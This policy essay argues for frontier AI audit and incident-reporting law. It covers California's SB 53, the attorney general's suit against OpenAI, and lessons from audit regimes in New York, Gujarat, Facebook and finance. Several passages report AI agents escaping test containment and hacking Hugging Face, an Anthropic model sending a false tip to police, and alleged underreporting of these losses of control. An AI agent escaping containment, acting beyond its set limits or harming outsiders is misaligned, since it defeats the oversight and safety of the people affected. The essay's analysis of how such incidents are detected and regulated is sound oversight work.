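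The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly analysis records that the late amendments, which also removed the audit clause, limited some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have covered incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including cases of a model acting on its own, even if nobody was injured. After the attack, Senator Wiener said Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

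On August 21, OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53, becoming the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better protect the whole development process against models that get around internal security. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

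That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it may be too narrow. It would probably not cover an agent that takes over the developer's own systems, which may be more dangerous because those systems keep the agent contained. It would probably also not cover the false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A better test would be whether a model acted outside the limits its developer had set and either affected an outsider or disabled a safeguard.

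A wider duty would bring in many more reports, and the state would need people to read them. The November 2026 Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists how to sort incident reports among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It concludes that the state needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Finding qualified people may be the hardest part. One person who worked on the report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

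Newsom's executive order of September 18 told state agencies to recommend measures on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The recommendations were due on November 16, the same day the attorney general sued OpenAI.

### The case California brought instead

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued 47 days later.

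In its caption, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

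The office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had said in August that it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring, and that the July incident hadn't affected its customers' data.

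If the allegation is true, even an attorney general with a subpoena couldn't quickly get a full list of incidents from a developer. An audit law could reduce the delay by requiring the developer to keep such a list for its auditor and give the attorney general a copy on request.

The Unfair Competition Law has advantages over SB 53 for a case like this. It bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state doesn't have to fit the attack into one of four categories. The time limit for bringing a case is four years. The office can also ask for court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine.

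Each fine is small, at $2,500 per violation per defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can count a misleading statement once for every person it reached. If a statement misled 100,000 customers, the maximum for the two entities would be $500 million.

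### Who else can sue

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and Illinois has the same rule. This gives developers one consistent reading of the law and spares them from settling weak claims brought by lawyers looking for a fee. The attorney general can also overlook a trivial breach that a rival or an activist would take to court.

The drawback is that the law goes unenforced if the attorney general's office doesn't act. The Midas Project could publish its analysis, but it had no right to an answer. Cities and counties can't easily enforce their own rules instead, because SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models. An attorney general is also an elected politician who may hesitate to confront one of the state's largest employers, or may be too eager to do so before an election.

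The Unfair Competition Law lets district attorneys, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property, get around the restriction. In November, four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want the court to order changes, not award damages. They will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for organisations whose main concern is future disasters.

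SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, but it does not reserve other remedies for that office. A private plaintiff could therefore argue that violating SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice that a court can stop under the Unfair Competition Law. Developers would reply that the legislature meant to bar private enforcement altogether. An audit law should state whether private parties can sue over violations.

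Audit laws would do well to allow limited private enforcement. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, lets private parties sue if they give 60 days' notice and no public prosecutor acts. It has also produced a steady stream of suits over minor breaches, because lawyers can earn fees from settlements. An audit law could copy the notice period but allow private suits only over missing documents, with a court order to publish as the only remedy. These cases would be short, since anyone can check whether a report is on a website. The attorney general would still handle disputes about what a framework means or whether a manager lied, and should have to answer any detailed complaint in writing within, say, 90 days.

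### A published audit report under other laws

An audit report can expose a developer to liability even if the audit law provides no penalty, because other laws punish companies for misleading people. If a developer advertises that it tests every model before release, but its audit report lists two that it released untested, a state can treat the advertisement as deceptive. States already use such laws against AI companies. Florida's Attorney General, for example, is suing OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

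Securities law can cost a company much more. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the SEC. If that document contains a materially false statement, or is misleading because it omits a fact, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. If investors bought $20 billion of new shares and the price fell 5% when an audit contradicted the filing, they would lose $1 billion, a thousand times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

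Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 10, 2026 warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. Such a warning mostly protects a company, because investors can't easily claim later that it hid the danger. A statement that the company follows its own safety rules exposes it to claims, since an auditor may find that it doesn't. A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility.

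Statements made in one legal setting can also be used quickly in another. Within days of Anthropic's warning, the nonprofits quoted it in their complaint as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their products are.

This outside liability gives an audit report more force than the fines alone, but it also gives developers more reason to keep reports vague. A developer facing a $1 billion investor suit will press its auditor much harder over one sentence than a developer facing a $1 million fine, and it will use every permitted redaction. The company still may not tell investors the opposite of a redacted finding, but they may never learn of the contradiction. Lawmakers can offset some of this pressure by ensuring that developers benefit from a good audit. Under California's new SB 813, a voluntary audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company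 over harm, according to Moses.

### The federal threat to state cases

A state can prove the facts of a violation and still lose its case because of federal law. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws can't cancel a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to ask a court to strike one down. The Justice Department has set up an AI Litigation Task Force for this purpose, and Moses lists California's laws among its targets.

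Federal lawyers could argue that one state is in effect regulating a national industry, or that a duty to publish safety information forces companies to speak. A judge persuaded by either argument could suspend enforcement during the case. A developer sued by a state could raise the same arguments in its defence. An audit duty is probably safest if the report goes confidentially to the attorney general, and most open to a free-speech challenge if the developer has to publish a summary.

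Congress could do more than the president, because a federal statute can override state law. The FRONTIER Act would restrict state audit requirements, but it lapses in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control that month, so a new bill would need their support as well as the president's signature. A bill that only overrides state laws is therefore unlikely. A bargain in which Congress creates a federal audit duty and overrides the state ones is still possible, since a Democrat, Lori Trahan, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act.

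If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 and the Illinois Act could both become unenforceable. California's Unfair Competition Law would probably survive because it applies to every business in the state, so the suit against OpenAI could continue. A state audit duty would not have this protection, so a drafter who expects federal preemption should ask Congress for a clause that keeps existing audit requirements in force until federal ones begin.

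## What happened to audit requirements in other fields

The first frontier audits are still to come, so evidence on whether audit duties change behaviour has to come from other fields. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and economists have run randomised trials on polluting factories in India. The evidence from Facebook's privacy assessments and financial auditing is less clear, but it concerns companies closer in size to the large AI developers.

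### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use software to score or select job candidates in a way that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats candidates of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law doesn't limit how unequal the results may be.

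Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

For that study, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

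The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The audit duty applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. When no audit can be found, the employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its use falls outside the law. It might also be looking for an auditor, be unaware of the law, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have chosen not to post its audit. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

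The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used its tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

Employers also seem to have held back bad results. US regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* examined were below that level. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a bad report could help someone win a discrimination suit that costs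 the employer far more than the city's fine.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 80%, so some employers did publish unflattering results. This figure differs so much from the earlier one partly because one audit contains many ratios. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the previous one.

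Some of the audits were poor. The law allows an auditor to use test data when there are too few real candidates, and in at least one case the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random-number function. An audit based on random scores can't show how the tool treats people. Researchers could discover the random scores without the city's help because the audit report was public.

### Who checked the employers

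New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the city received only two about the tools the law covers in that period. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

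The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as auditor independence and data quality. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or asked for the help available from the city's technology office. It had also taken its list of companies from researchers who collect published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that never hired an auditor.

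*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, performs these audits. The department blamed a lack of resources, which suggests that the Comptroller was right that it has the power.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help and monitor whether employers have their yearly audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

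The department may now be more willing to enforce the law. In 2026 Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, became its commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The published studies of employers' compliance predate these changes.

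Every employer covered by Local Law 144 faced the same duty to publish, small fines and lack of checking, so we can't tell from the record which of these features mattered most. Frontier developers are less likely than these employers to publish nothing, because there are only a few of them and journalists would soon notice a missing audit from one of the best-known AI companies.

Two of the New York problems do apply to frontier AI developers. A developer also decides for itself which of its models are above the computing threshold, using figures that outsiders can't see. And a developer that expects lawsuits has the same reason as an employer to hide a bad finding, even if it can only do so through redactions or delay. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency collect every report and keep them all on one public page, which would be an inexpensive safeguard against reports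 being overwritten.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what a better design can achieve, which New York's experience of weak enforcement cannot. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and covered every plant that appeared to need a yearly audit by a private firm in two industrial regions, 473 plants in total.

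Gujarat had required these audits since 1996. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

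The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules.

| | Usual system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | Almost none | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

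The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors, to measure how honest the reports were. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that seemed to pass by a wide margin would have attracted more attention from the regulator.

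Under the new rules, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors' readings under the usual system were too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the readings vary). The new rules raised readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the trial than at the others. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. These plants also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit.

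Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more honestly at the plants in the trial, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. This is a reason for an AI law not to rely on rules about auditors' qualifications, which Gujarat already had.

The trial tested its four changes together, so it can't show which of them caused the results. The researchers think the changes depend on each other. For instance, a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and an auditor that needs the plant to rehire it still gains from a reputation for leniency. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence, though, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself in the second year.

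The reform did not get more plants audited either. Gujarat can close a plant that submits no audit and cut off its water and electricity, yet in each year only 64% to 74% of plants in either group submitted one. Some of the others had closed or disputed that they owed an audit, but the rest risked the penalties.

If only five AI developers had to be audited each year, re-checking 20% of the audits would cover one developer, and the other four would know early on that their audits would not be re-checked. It would be better for a second firm to re-check a randomly chosen fifth of the findings in every audit. That firm would need the first auditor's working papers and the developer's original records.

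Re-checks are also more limited for AI audits than they were in the pollution trial. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but an executive decides to release a model only once, so a second auditor can examine only the remaining files. If the developer has forged those files, both auditors may be fooled. Re-checks catch a careless or compliant auditor much more reliably than a dishonest client.

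Having the state assign and pay the auditor is easier to apply to AI, where the case for it may be even stronger. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms serving hundreds of plants, whereas a firm that audits two frontier developers could lose half of its income by upsetting one of them. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few firms are qualified and some may already work for a rival, but a regulator could still choose from a short list.

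### More inspections with no more penalties

While the audit trial was running, the same four economists also tested having the regulator's own staff inspect plants in Gujarat more often. They published the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* in 2018.

Plants the researchers picked at random for extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, though the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. Slightly more of them met the standards, but their average emissions did not fall significantly.

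This is probably evidence that findings without sanctions achieve little, but the researchers did not vary the penalties at random. The extra inspections went to ordinary plants, whereas the regulator's staff normally chose the plants they suspected of the worst pollution. So most of the new violations were minor ones that the regulator would not have punished severely anyway. Plants might have responded to the same number of visits if the inspectors had chosen where to go.

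The audit trial makes the first explanation more plausible. Its plants cut their emissions even though the regulator had admitted giving audit reports only a cursory review. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants expected the regulator to act once it could trust the reports. The regulator already punished plants when it had evidence. Its files link 8,627 inspections to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to cutting off the electricity. More accurate findings could therefore lead to punishment that plants already took seriously.

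An attorney general who has never brought a case under an AI audit law can't make that threat. For the first developers audited, whether the state acts on a serious finding may matter more than how many findings the auditor makes. A small group of companies can also watch each other's cases closely, so one early penalty for a grave breach could influence all of them. A regulator with only five companies to supervise doesn't need random visits to find the worst offender, so the loss of targeting that weakened the inspection trial is less of a danger.

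### Facebook's favourable assessments

Facebook resembles a large AI developer much more closely than a textile plant does. Under its 2012 settlement with the FTC, it had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, whose assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' data was protected.

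In that period, Cambridge Analytica held data on Facebook users that an academic had collected through a personality quiz and passed on against Facebook's rules. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The academic collected most of the data before February 2015, but Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, during the period PwC assessed.

The terms of the FTC's order help explain the favourable result. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that they were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance. The order did not require a list of serious incidents or an independent search for outside developers who had misused data. PwC tested the controls that Facebook's management had identified and gave its opinion on management's assertion that the controls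 worked. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that such assessments fall well short of what most people understand by an audit.

The reporting requirements were also weak. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but it could keep the later ones unless the FTC asked for them. When the 2017 assessment became public after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, large parts were redacted, so readers could not tell how PwC had tested the relevant controls or whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

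This was one failure at one company, and PwC might have missed the problem even with a wider brief. Nobody knows how many other problems the assessments prevented. But the FTC evidently thought the assessor's reliance on management was a weakness, because its 2019 order required the assessor to do its own testing.

The same problem could arise in audits of compliance with a frontier AI framework. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a procedure for handling incidents, and that staff have been trained in it, may sign a favourable report in the same year that AI agents escape from a test. The auditor should have to start by asking for every known incident and searching logs for others, and then examine whether the controls worked in those cases. The Illinois Act gives its auditor wider access than the 2012 order gave PwC, but the audit does not cover incident reporting.

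Facebook also paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had told investors users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. The penalty came under securities law and did not result from the favourable assessments.

### What criminal penalties did in finance

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the obvious case for studying the effect of criminal penalties. It made executives liable to imprisonment for certifying false accounts, created a regulator for auditors and required companies to disclose weaknesses in their financial controls.

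The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared US companies before and after the Act. Companies' use of accounting estimates to make their profits look better grew until 2002 and then declined. But companies more often changed real decisions instead, for example by cutting research or advertising to reach a profit target. Such cuts are much harder for an auditor to challenge than an accounting estimate.

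The study can't separate the effect of the threat of prison from the effects of the rest of the Act, the shock of Enron and the collapse of Arthur Andersen. It does suggest that drafters should expect either of two responses from a developer that fears punishment for breaking its framework. The developer may stop breaking it, which would make people safer, or it may avoid punishment without improving safety, by rewriting the framework to promise less and moving risky work to models the audit doesn't cover.

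The evidence on re-checking is somewhat clearer. The new regulator inspects foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux, another accounting researcher, compared firms open to inspection with firms that were not, and found that the first group was more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it agrees with the results from Gujarat and comes from a setting with large companies and professional auditors.

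Research on credit ratings supports the concern about companies paying their own auditors. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the other services an auditor could sell to its clients but left companies paying for their own audits, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. An AI law that had the state choose and pay the auditor would therefore go further than financial regulation did after Enron, and would do so on the evidence of one very good trial in a different industry.
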